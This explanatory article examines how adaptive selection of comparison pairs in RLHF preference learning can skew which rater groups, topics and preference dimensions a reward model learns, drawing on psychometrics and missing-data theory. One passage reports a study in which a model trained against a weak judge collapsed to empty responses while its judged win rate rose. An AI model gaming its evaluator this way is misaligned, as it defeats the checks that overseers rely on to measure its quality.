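# How adaptive query selection in preference learning can distort which human values get learned

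## Learning preferences from comparisons, and why the choice of questions matters

Preference learning infers what people want from the choices they make. For language models, a person usually reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers use many such answers to train a separate model, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

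Human answers cost money, so many projects use an algorithm to pick the next pair of responses for people to compare, usually a pair on which the partly trained reward model is unsure. This saves labour, but it also means that the model's current state determines which questions people answer and, in some designs, which people answer them. The values the model learns may depend on those choices. Designers of computerised exams, who also choose each question based on earlier answers, have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

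In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this often goes badly because success in many tasks is hard to define formally, and a system that maximises a flawed reward tends to find its loopholes. They trace the alternative, learning the objective from people's comparisons, to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response for a model to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

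### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and includes advice to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second. The prompt and its two responses form a comparison pair.

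A reward model gives each response a number, r. Engineers often build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and adding a new layer that outputs a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the Ramaphosa response scores 1.5 and the Zuma response 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa response is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

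Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. Each answer pushes on the gap between two scores with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite answer, so answers predicted with high probability change the model little. In the example, a choice of Ramaphosa widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a choice of Zuma would have narrowed it with a strength of 0.73.

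The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of its predictions. Comparisons therefore reveal relative rewards, not absolute ones. The formula also has no term for the rater, so it models every answer as a draw from one shared set of preferences.

The pairs that people compare also limit what a reward model can learn. The two responses about the president differ in accuracy, length and caution, and the rater's choice does not show which of these mattered. Each is a preference dimension, a quality that people weigh when they compare responses. In the simplest reward model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. This regression can separate the weight on caution from the weight on length only if the data contain enough pairs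 in which caution and length vary separately.

### Letting the model choose the questions

A careful comparison takes time and sometimes expertise. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each comparison may require specialist knowledge. When pairs are drawn at random, much of this effort goes to comparisons whose outcome anyone could predict.

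Adaptive selection tries to avoid that waste by choosing the next comparison pair, or the next rater, from what earlier answers have shown. It runs in a loop:

1. Score the pool. The current reward model makes a prediction for every candidate pair, and a selection rule ranks the candidates by how useful an answer would be.
2. Ask. Raters answer the top-ranked pair or, more often, a batch of them.
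3. Refit. The new answers join the old ones, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind. For each prompt, a pool of 30 language models supplies responses, and a set of small neural networks scores each one. The average of the scores is the reward estimate, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. The selection rule picks two responses, a judge compares them, and the reward model trains again before the next batch of prompts. With the best selection rules, the pipeline matched or beat earlier methods on as little as a sixth of the annotated data. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a textbook with lecture slides, gives a similar figure for the possible saving, 80 per cent of annotation cost.

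However, that experiment used a single large language model as the judge, instead of human raters, so that the work could scale. It therefore had no rater groups. The result shows that adaptive selection can be efficient when all the answers come from one source, but it doesn't show what happens when they come from many people.

Adaptive query selection may not help when the answers come from a crowd. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes an adaptive method for simulated control tasks and tests it mainly on synthetic answers from a perfectly consistent judge. On crowd-sourced human answers, none of the methods compared did better with adaptive queries than with random ones. All of them fitted those answers poorly, so it is unclear whether disagreement among raters was the cause. The paper's method was also designed for a single annotator.

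Liu and colleagues describe designs that choose the rater as well as the pair, on the grounds that some raters' answers track the underlying reward more closely than others'. The algorithm then controls both what people see and whom it asks.

### The same loop in an exam hall

Computerised adaptive testing applies the loop to examinees. According to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), adaptive testing began with Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, and major admissions tests such as the GRE and GMAT adopted the computerised form. After each answer, the system re-estimates the examinee's proficiency and picks the next question from a bank, typically one that the examinee has about a 50 per cent chance of getting right. It stops according to a preset rule. Zhuang and colleagues compare the question bank to unlabelled data in machine learning and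 the examinee to the annotator.

Psychometricians, the people who study such measurement, call a test question an item. Its counterpart in preference learning is a comparison pair. Their simplest model of an answer, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Replacing θ with r_A and b with r_B turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Andrich pointed out in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) that the two equations have the same structure, with the person taking the place of the second object in the comparison. One can think of each test answer as a contest between a person and a question.

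The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination parameter a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around the item's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) uses 1.7a where this version has a; the constant changes only the scale. Some reward models multiply the gap r_A − r_B by a similar factor, but it usually describes how reliable the rater is, whereas discrimination is a property of the item.

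These models make it possible to calculate how much an answer is worth before anyone gives it. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the slope of the log-probability with respect to ability is a(y − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. The average square of that slope is the item's Fisher information:

I = a²p(1 − p)

For a fixed value of a, information peaks at p = 0.5. With a equal to 1, it is 0.25 at the peak, about 0.20 at p = 0.73 and under 0.05 at p = 0.95. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, shows that information adds up across items and that the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires a total of 4, which takes 16 items at p = 0.5 but about 84 at p = 0.95, so it is appealing to ask questions whose two answers are about equally likely.

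Stanford and Liu and colleagues both show that the same p(1 − p) appears when the item is a comparison pair. But a reward model has many parameters, whereas the Rasch model has one ability per person, so p(1 − p) now multiplies a matrix built from the differences between the two responses' features. A comparison therefore gives information only about qualities on which the responses differ. If two replies are equally warm but differ in caution, comparing them gives information about the weight on caution but not the weight on warmth, however close p is to one half. Selection rules use these quantities differently, and some favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality over near-ties.

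### Where the analogy stops

When an examinee has a 50 per cent chance of answering a test item correctly, the item matches that person's level, and the answer helps to place them on the scale. An even split on a comparison pair is harder to interpret because the pair has no right answer. The split may mean that the model has seen too little data, that the two responses are equally good, or that half the raters firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other. Collecting more answers will resolve it only if the cause is too little data.

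A test is also meant to score the person who takes it, while preference learning scores the responses and usually not the raters. Andrich's derivation shows why the formula doesn't need a score for the rater. If a rater in a generous mood sees every response as somewhat better than it is, the generosity raises both responses in a pair equally and cancels out when the rater compares them. A taste for particular responses doesn't cancel out. Andrich sets such tastes aside as unlikely for test items, but they are hard to set aside for responses to political or medical prompts, because differences in taste are part of what a developer wants to learn about.

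This changes the harm that uneven selection does. Badly matched questions make an examinee's score less precise, but the score is still the examinee's own. A rater whom the algorithm seldom asks, however, has little influence on a reward model that will serve everyone.

Test makers also have the advantage of calibrating their items on earlier test takers and holding the difficulties fixed during the exam. In preference learning, the scores used to select pairs come from the answers to previously selected pairs, so an early error can affect which pairs come next.

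### Change and distortion

The target mix is the shares of people, content regions and preference dimensions that a reward model is meant to represent. Without specifying it, we can't say whether selection has skewed the model. A content region is a class of prompts, such as medical advice or political questions. The developer of a health assistant might want raters in proportion to a country's adult population, half of the prompts from medicine, and equal attention to caution and clarity. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty once raters differ, because an average over everyone, an estimate for each group and an estimate for each user are different quantities. Stanford treats the choice as unavoidable, since any strategy for picking queries also determines who gets asked.

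Adaptive selection can pull the learned values away from the target mix in each of its three parts:

- Rater groups: in Stanford's example of an assistant for peer reviewers, a system that sends more queries to people who write long, prompt reviews collects too few answers from junior researchers and non-native English speakers.
- Preference dimensions: if the model is unsure mainly about how long a response should be, most of the selected pairs will set long against short, and the data will hold little about caution.
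- Content regions: if political prompts keep producing even splits, they keep rising to the top of the ranking, and medical prompts go short of answers.

One can test whether selection changes what the model learns by fitting the same reward model to adaptively selected answers and to randomly drawn ones, then comparing the results. Selection need not have a lasting effect. Zhao and Jun's guarantees, for instance, assume that one true set of parameters accounts for every answer. Under that assumption, extra answers about some pairs make the estimate more precise without changing the value it converges to (missing-data theory gives the exact conditions). But when people differ and the model has no term for the difference, the result depends on who answered.

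Such a change can be called a distortion only relative to a stated target mix of users. For example, two equally large groups of users might compare a short response with a long one, with 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second preferring the short one. Answers drawn evenly from both groups would favour the short response 60 to 40, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41. If the selection rule sends four in five queries to the first group, the short response wins 72 per cent of the time and the gap grows to 0.94. If it sends four in five to the second group, the short response wins only 48 per cent of the time, so the fitted model ranks the long response higher.

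Selection changed the result. For a developer who wants to give the two groups equal weight, both fits from uneven samples are distorted, and the second reverses the order of the responses. But if the first group makes up four fifths of the population the product is for, 0.94 is the right answer and the evenly drawn sample gives the wrong one.

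## Choosing the rule that picks the next comparison

The selection rule determines what kind of pairs make up the dataset. Some rules favour pairs for which the model predicts a nearly even preference, while others favour pairs whose answers would change the model most. A newer family favours pairs with an obvious winner, so two rules can rank the same pool of pairs in nearly opposite orders.

### Predictive entropy

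The cheapest rule needs only the reward model's own prediction. If p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response, the predictive entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is the predicted probability that one option is preferred to the other, the entropy of the comparison is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.88 at p = 0.7 and 0.47 at p = 0.9. The pairs with the highest entropy are therefore those with p nearest to one half. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) plotted the pairs chosen by several rules on a plane where a simulated reward had two peaks. The entropy rule paired points with nearly equal estimated rewards, so its comparisons traced the contour lines of the reward function.

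Entropy is the same whether an even split comes from too little data, equally good responses or divided raters. An entropy-based rule therefore selects too many pairs that divide raters or contain near-equivalent responses, for which entropy stays close to 1 however many answers come in. It selects too few pairs on which the model is confident, including those it gets wrong.

Zhao and Jun refine the idea by taking into account how precisely the model knows the gap between the two responses. Their score is

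score = (half-width of the confidence interval for the gap) − |estimated gap|

The score is positive only when the interval contains zero, so that the data do not yet show which response wins. Suppose the gap is 2 ± 1.5 on one pair and 0.1 ± 0.3 on another. The first interval is five times as wide but lies entirely above zero, so the first pair scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, while the second scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

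Zhao and Jun's rule can require far fewer answers than a rule that evens out uncertainty everywhere. In one of their examples, there are d unrelated comparisons, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, evening out uncertainty requires d/ε² answers, while their rule requires d + 1/ε². With ten comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 answers against 110.

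However, the theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied, because the 1/ε² term grows without limit as the gap shrinks, reaching 10,000 at a gap of 0.01. If half the raters firmly prefer one response and half the other, the gap in a model fitted to all of them is zero, and no number of answers will make the interval exclude zero. Once the other pairs are settled, the rule uses all the remaining comparisons on this pair.

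### Ensemble disagreement and information gain

Developers need more than one prediction per pair to tell whether the reward model lacks data or people are consistently divided. They commonly train an ensemble, which is several copies of the reward model, often five, that start from different random parameters. The copies' predictions converge where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce. The disagreement rule ranks pairs by the variance of these predictions.

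Expected information gain uses the same predictions differently. It also goes by the name BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. With p₁, p₂ and so on for the predictions of the ensemble members, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the predictions and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty about the answer.
2. Take the entropy of each member's own prediction and average those. This is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was right.
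3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

Consider three pairs and an ensemble of three models. Raters have answered pair A many times and are split. Pair B is unlike anything in the data. Pair C has a clear winner.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) | Size of predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
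| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

For pair B, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the difference is 0.35 bits. For pair A, every member has an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 0.

Working through an answer to pair B confirms the figure. Before the answer, the three members are equally credible, so the uncertainty about which is right is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the rater picks the first response, Bayes' rule changes the members' weights to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, in proportion to the probability each gave that answer. The uncertainty falls by 0.35 bits to 1.23, and the opposite answer would reduce it by the same amount. An answer to pair A leaves the weights unchanged because every member gave it the same probability.

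Entropy can be equally high for a pair that the ensemble members agree divides people and a pair on which the members' predictions differ. A project that selects comparisons by entropy will therefore keep asking about the first kind of pair. Information gain stops selecting such a pair once the members agree on how people split. Early in data collection, the members may well differ about the pair, so information gain will still select it.

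Disagreement and information gain agree on these three pairs but can differ on others. A pair with predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has the same variance as one with predictions of 0.79, 0.89 and 0.99, but the information gain is 0.019 bits for the first and 0.059 bits for the second. The same difference in probability matters more near certainty, where it changes the odds more. Information gain therefore favours pairs that probably have a clear winner more than disagreement does.

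The evidence favours information gain, though it comes from robotics. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares three rules on simulated control tasks, using five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule whose queries did at least as well as random ones under all five.

Both rules can miss useful comparisons. The members of an ensemble share a design and a training set, so they can all make the same mistake, in which case the variance and the information gain are both zero. For example, if the reward model has no term for differences between people, every member will miss those differences. Information gain is also low for pairs that divide raters once the ensemble has learned the overall split, so that rule neglects them. A developer may still care about those pairs in order to learn which raters are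 on which side, which requires choosing raters as well as pairs.

### D-optimal design

The rules so far score each pair by its predicted answer. D-optimal design, which comes from the classical statistics of experiments, also looks at the qualities on which the two responses differ. Let xᵢ be the list of differences between the features of the two responses in pair i. The rule chooses the batch of pairs that maximises

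det( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ )

The matrix inside the determinant is the Fisher information for the reward model's weights. Its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

Suppose a reward model has two features, caution and warmth, and we can ask ten questions. Each available pair differs by one unit in one of the two features, and the model gives each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With n caution pairs and 10 − n warmth pairs, the determinant of the information matrix is 0.0625 × n(10 − n). It is 0 if all ten questions concern caution, 0.56 if nine do, and 1.56 if the questions are split equally. Entropy is the same for all these pairs, so choosing by entropy could result in ten questions about caution. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant, which gives some protection against neglecting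 a whole preference dimension.

The protection extends only to qualities that the features capture. Shen and colleagues take their features from the last hidden layer of the reward model, and they acknowledge that the method relies on these features being informative. If two responses differ in a quality that the layer barely represents, xᵢ is close to zero and the pair gets a very low score. The rule favours pairs of responses that lie far apart in unusual directions over pairs of similar responses with one subtle difference. On the simulated plane, it often compared many points with a single anchor point.

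Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use a close relative that scores one pair at a time:

score = √( xᵀH⁻¹x )

H is the sum of the information from the pairs already answered, plus a small constant matrix that makes it invertible. The score is high when x points in a direction that earlier questions have left uncertain. In each round, the algorithm finds the highest-scoring pair of responses for every prompt, picks the highest-scoring of these pairs, asks a rater to compare the two responses, and refits the model.

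For their larger experiments, Das and colleagues left the p(1 − p) factors out of H, which then takes less computation to update. As a result, the score depends on which pairs raters have already seen but not on what they answered, so one could write the whole list of questions before collecting any answers.

Choosing comparisons to cover the features is most useful early in data collection. Zhao and Jun tested several rules on Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons about helpful and harmless responses, in batches of 50 questions. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, which they attribute to its ignoring the answers. Their own rule combines the two signals by scoring each pair on its interval width minus its estimated gap. It led throughout, although picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gap, which is equivalent to using entropy, started slowly and eventually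 caught up.

### Rules that look for large quality gaps

In the three-pair example, no rule described so far would put pair C first, because everyone can guess the answer. Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that would. Both rules build on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that a language model learns more from the difference in quality between two responses than from the quality of either one.

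DeltaUCB and Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) both start with an interval for each response's score, equal to the ensemble's average plus or minus a multiple of its spread. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's. DRTS draws a random score from each response's interval and keeps the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and keeps the response with the lowest, repeating this second step if it lands on the same response. Because the draws are random, DRTS occasionally picks a response whose quality is uncertain.

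Suppose a prompt has three responses, with scores of 2 ± 0.2 for X, 0.5 ± 1.5 for Y and −1 ± 0.2 for Z. DeltaUCB picks X and Z because their scores could differ by as much as 3.4, compared with 3.2 for either pair that includes Y. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, X already has about a 95 per cent chance of beating Z. InfoMax, an uncertainty rule that Melikidze and colleagues also tested, picks the pair whose predicted probability has the widest interval. That interval is 0.93 to 0.97 for X against Z and 0.45 to 0.96 for either pair that includes Y, so InfoMax picks a pair with Y.

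The resulting datasets look very different. A large language model graded all responses from 1 to 5:

| Rule | Mean grade, preferred response | Mean grade, rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 |

InfoMax picked responses from small, older models disproportionately often. Melikidze and colleagues explain that such models are erratic, so the ensemble's predictions about them are uncertain, whereas the newest large models nearly always do well. Double Thompson Sampling, an established rule designed to find the two best responses, filled its dataset with excellent responses that hardly differed. DRTS and DeltaUCB pair the best response with the worst.

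Gap-seeking rules therefore collect many comparisons between good and bad work, and few between two good responses that reflect different priorities. People would seldom be asked to choose between a competent cautious answer and a competent frank one. This saves money on pairs where people are already known to be split, but it also leaves out most questions on which their values differ.

### How many answers adaptive selection saves

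Das and colleagues made an early case against random selection, partly with a constructed example. In all but one of its N prompts, the better response depends on the same quality. In the remaining prompt, it depends on a second quality that the others give no information about. A developer who draws T prompts at random will probably miss that prompt, and the fitted model will then rank its two responses the wrong way round. Das and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98 per cent when T is 100 and N is 10,000. Random selection can therefore neglect rare content too, but the failure counts as serious only because they measure error on the worst prompt. The average error over all the prompts would be very small.

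Their main experiment used film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A sentiment classifier stood in for the raters and always preferred the more positive text. A reward model trained on 5 per cent of the 5,000 available comparisons, chosen adaptively, was more accurate than one trained on 40 per cent chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, the adaptive version, now with 10 per cent of the comparisons, won 60 to 40 against the random one.

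On the Anthropic data, with a newer two-billion-parameter model, adaptive selection won by the same margin. But for this test, Das and colleagues built a training pool in which 56 per cent of the pairs were near-ties, compared with about 43 per cent in the source data. They acknowledge that random selection is more likely to do badly in such a pool.

Shen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight rules on two datasets, with responses from three language models of two to eight billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts at random, formed 22,500 candidate pairs, and used the rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 of them. An existing reward model supplied the answers. They checked how well the new model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier questions did best and varied least between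 runs. Smaller batches with more frequent refitting helped both.

Melikidze and colleagues report, as their main result, equal or better performance with as little as a sixth of the data. This result applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 chosen at random.

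Reward models gained much less. They needed about 40,000 adaptively chosen comparisons to match the full original dataset of roughly 60,000, or about a third fewer. On a standard test of reward models, random selection raised the score by 0.278 over the starting point, compared with 0.312 for DRTS and 0.339 for DeltaUCB. But when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two adaptive runs with five random seeds to check stability, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection.

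The most sceptical result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online DPO, in which the language model under training writes the responses, a judge compares them, and the model updates before writing more. Their adaptive rule has two stages. It first picks the prompts on which the model's own responses are least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model. (The first stage measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not about which response a rater will prefer.)

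Adaptive selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. On prompts about harmlessness, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 85 per cent of the time after training on random pairs and 66 per cent after training on adaptively selected pairs. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the adaptive rule and 9 seconds without it.

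Adaptive selection did help prevent collapses that occurred in some runs with a weak judge, where the model learned to score well with the judge while losing its general abilities. In one case the Gemma model eventually produced only empty responses, yet its win rate rose above 70 per cent. Such collapses were common with random selection on the Gemma model and rare with the adaptive rule. Oh and colleagues see this as a niche benefit that hardly justifies the computing time.

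### What could reconcile these results

The candidate pool is probably the most important difference. In Melikidze and colleagues' pool, the largest language model was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, so a selection rule could find pairs with large gaps in quality. In online DPO, all the responses to a prompt come from one model at one stage of training. Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any pair from such a pool is informative, which leaves little for selection to add. Das and colleagues chose one of their pools so that random selection would do poorly.

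Oh and colleagues also point to the strength of modern base models, which need little steering after pretraining. This fits the large savings with GPT-2, but it can't be the full explanation. The model Melikidze and colleagues trained has eight billion parameters, more than any in the online DPO study, and it still gained a great deal from DRTS and DeltaUCB.

The results also depend on the evaluator. In the study by Melikidze and colleagues, much of the average gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the responses. DRTS improved the score there by 0.259 and random selection by 0.077. DRTS also led on mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, but by less. In the online DPO study, the ranking of the two methods changed with the judge.

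Finally, "adaptive selection" covers rules that have little in common. In the DPO experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax and Double Thompson Sampling did worse than random selection, which partly agrees with the sceptical results. Oh and colleagues tested only one adaptive rule, on models of up to seven billion parameters. It seems that a rule suited to a varied pool can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, but an ill-suited rule can waste answers.

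### What average accuracy leaves out

None of these studies reports results by rater group, and most could not have. Das, Shen, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues got their answers from a classifier, a reward model or a language model, so each experiment effectively had a single rater. Zhao and Jun used answers from people but report one accuracy figure for the whole test set.

These studies also don't show how the choice of rule affects accuracy across content regions that compete for the same budget. Shen's team and Oh's team separate helpfulness from harmlessness, but they train a different model on each, so questions about one could not take budget from questions about the other. Melikidze and colleagues report separate scores for benchmarks such as mathematics and truthfulness. However, they collect exactly one comparison for every prompt, which fixes the mix of topics in advance, so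 the rule can change only which responses raters see. Das's team and Oh's team let the rule choose the prompts too. A rule that favours prompts with unpredictable responses may well select open-ended requests over factual ones, but neither study checks this.

Average accuracy cannot reveal this kind of distortion. Suppose four fifths of the test answers come from one group of raters and one fifth from another. A reward model that predicts both groups with 75 per cent accuracy averages 75 per cent. So does a model that is right 80 per cent of the time for the larger group and 55 per cent for the smaller one, which is barely better than chance. If random selection produced the first model and an adaptive rule produced the second with a sixth of the answers, a study that reported only the average would show that the adaptive rule needed fewer answers, but not that it made predictions worse for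 the smaller group.

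## Checking whether the selection can be ignored when the model is fitted

A lopsided set of comparisons does not necessarily produce a lopsided reward model. The model is fitted to how people answered the pairs they were asked about, so asking more questions about length doesn't in itself make the model score long responses higher. Under certain conditions, a developer can therefore fit the reward model as if the list of pairs had been fixed in advance. Statisticians call such selection ignorable, meaning that likelihood or Bayesian fitting is valid without modelling how the pairs were selected.

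### How the selection drops out of the fit

The pairs a rater never saw can be treated as missing data, or gaps in a table with one row per rater and one column per pair. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) gave two conditions under which likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore the process that made the gaps. First, the answers must be missing at random. The chance of this pattern of gaps may depend on the answers people gave, but not on those they would have given to the pairs they didn't see. Second, the parameters of the process that makes the gaps must be distinct from the parameters of interest, so that knowing one gives no information about the other.

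Adaptive selection can meet both conditions. Let xₜ be the pair in question t, yₜ the answer, θ the parameters of the reward model and hₜ everything recorded before question t. The selection rule picks xₜ with probability q(xₜ | hₜ), and the rater gives the answer yₜ with probability p(yₜ | xₜ, θ). The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms over all questions:

L(θ) = ∏ q(xₜ | hₜ) p(yₜ | xₜ, θ)

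Taking logarithms separates the selection from the answers:

log L(θ) = Σ log q(xₜ | hₜ) + Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ, θ)

The first sum doesn't contain θ, so it is a constant, and the value of θ that maximises the second sum also maximises the total. In a Bayesian analysis, normalising the posterior cancels this constant.

The true θ does not enter the first sum, even when the rule ranks pairs by the model's own estimates. Those estimates are computed from the recorded choices, so given those choices, the true θ has no further influence on which pair is shown next. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* for surveys and recommender systems that base each menu on a person's earlier choices. The same holds for rules that involve chance, such as Thompson sampling, because the random draws depend only on the recorded choices.

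The argument holds only if q depends only on recorded answers and chance, all of those answers appear in the second sum, and p is the right model of how people answer. The last requirement is demanding. MacKay (1992) remarked in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that his criteria all assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

*Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) applies Rubin's conditions to adaptive tests and to exams where people run out of time, leave questions blank or choose which questions to answer. Raters do similar things. If people skip a pair about abortion because one of the responses offends them, whether their answer is missing depends on what it would have been, and accounting for the selection rule can't correct for that.

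### Internal and external selection

Whether an adaptive design meets the conditions depends largely on where its information comes from. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, call selection internal when it uses only the answers within the test, as when a computer picks harder questions for someone who has done well so far. They call it external when it uses something from outside the test, such as the examinee's level of education. With g for a person's route through the test, y for their recorded answers and θ now standing for their ability, the two cases are

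internal: P(g | θ, y) = P(g | y)

external: P(g | θ, y) = P(g | θ), which differs from P(g | y)

Once the answers are known, knowing the person's ability adds no information about an internal route. It does add information about an external route, because education is related to ability in ways that the recorded answers don't fully capture.

With internal selection, the analyst should fit one model to everyone and leave the route out, but with external selection the model should include the route, for example by letting each group have its own distribution of ability.

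Jewsbury and colleagues simulated 60,000 test takers to show what happens when an analyst mixes these up. In the internal design, everyone answered a routing module of 16 to 18 items and was then assigned an easy, medium or hard module based on their score. In the external design, three groups of 20,000 with different average abilities went straight to their assigned modules. The team repeated each simulation 100 times and fitted both kinds of model. The table gives the average bias in the estimates of the items' discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

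| Items | Internal, groups left out (correct) | Internal, groups included | External, groups left out | External, groups included (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.72 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Hard | −0.01 | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

With the right analysis, the bias never exceeded 0.03. Including the routes as groups in the internal design caused the most bias, although it looks like the more careful choice. Two people of equal ability can be sent to different modules because one of them was lucky on the routing items. The grouped model assumes that equally able people do equally well on those items whichever module they go on to, which is false because their performance on those items determines the module. In effect, the model counts that performance twice and exaggerates the difference between the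 groups. Leaving the groups out of the external design understates the difference.

A pipeline that ranks comparison pairs by the reward model's uncertainty selects internally. If it assigns pairs by the rater's country, it selects externally, and the fit needs a term for country wherever people in different countries have different preferences. Real designs often combine the two. Jewsbury and colleagues give the example of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, which routes people by their answers but also by education, native language and familiarity with computers. They recommend modelling the outside information and ignoring the adaptive routes. The same reasoning gives a rough guide for preference data:

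| What decides whether an answer is in the data | What the fit needs |
|---|---|
| The reward model's uncertainty after earlier rounds | All the earlier answers, and no term for the round or branch |
| The rater's own earlier answers | Those answers, and a model of how raters differ |
| The rater's country or profession | A term for country or profession |
| The rater's decision to skip a pair | A model of skipping |
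| A filter that deletes answers the developer distrusts | The deleted answers, or a model of the filter |

### Answers that go missing from the fit

Developers often treat early answers as a pilot and discard them once they have improved the instructions. If those answers influenced which raters saw which questions, discarding them means the selection is no longer ignorable. For example, 1,000 raters might be split evenly between those who choose a cautious response over a frank one 80 per cent of the time and those who do so 20 per cent of the time, so that half of all answers are cautious. Everyone answers a pilot question, and the 500 who chose the frank response get a second question of the same kind. Only 100 of these 500 lean towards caution. They give 80 cautious answers and the other 400 also give 80, for a total of 160. A developer who keeps only the second round would conclude that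 32 per cent of people prefer caution.

Adding the pilot answers back recovers the even split if the model allows for two kinds of rater, because the pilot shows that the second question went mostly to people who favour frankness. A model without a term for the rater would still estimate 44 per cent from all the answers, because it wrongly assumes that the raters have the same preferences. If they did, and their errors were independent, the second-round answers would still be a fair sample, and leaving out the pilot would only make the estimate less precise.

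Danaf and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a simulation of 10,000 people choosing among monthly travel plans. The first two menus were random, and each later menu offered the three plans, out of ten, that the person seemed most likely to want. On average, people were willing to pay $100 a month for access to public transport. A fit to the first three menus gave an estimate of $96, but a fit to the third menu alone gave $191, because people who had shown a liking for public transport were now seeing more plans that included it. The error shrank as later menus were added, and a fit to menus 3 to 16 gave the correct $100, though its estimate of people's general reluctance to buy any plan was still off by about a sixth.

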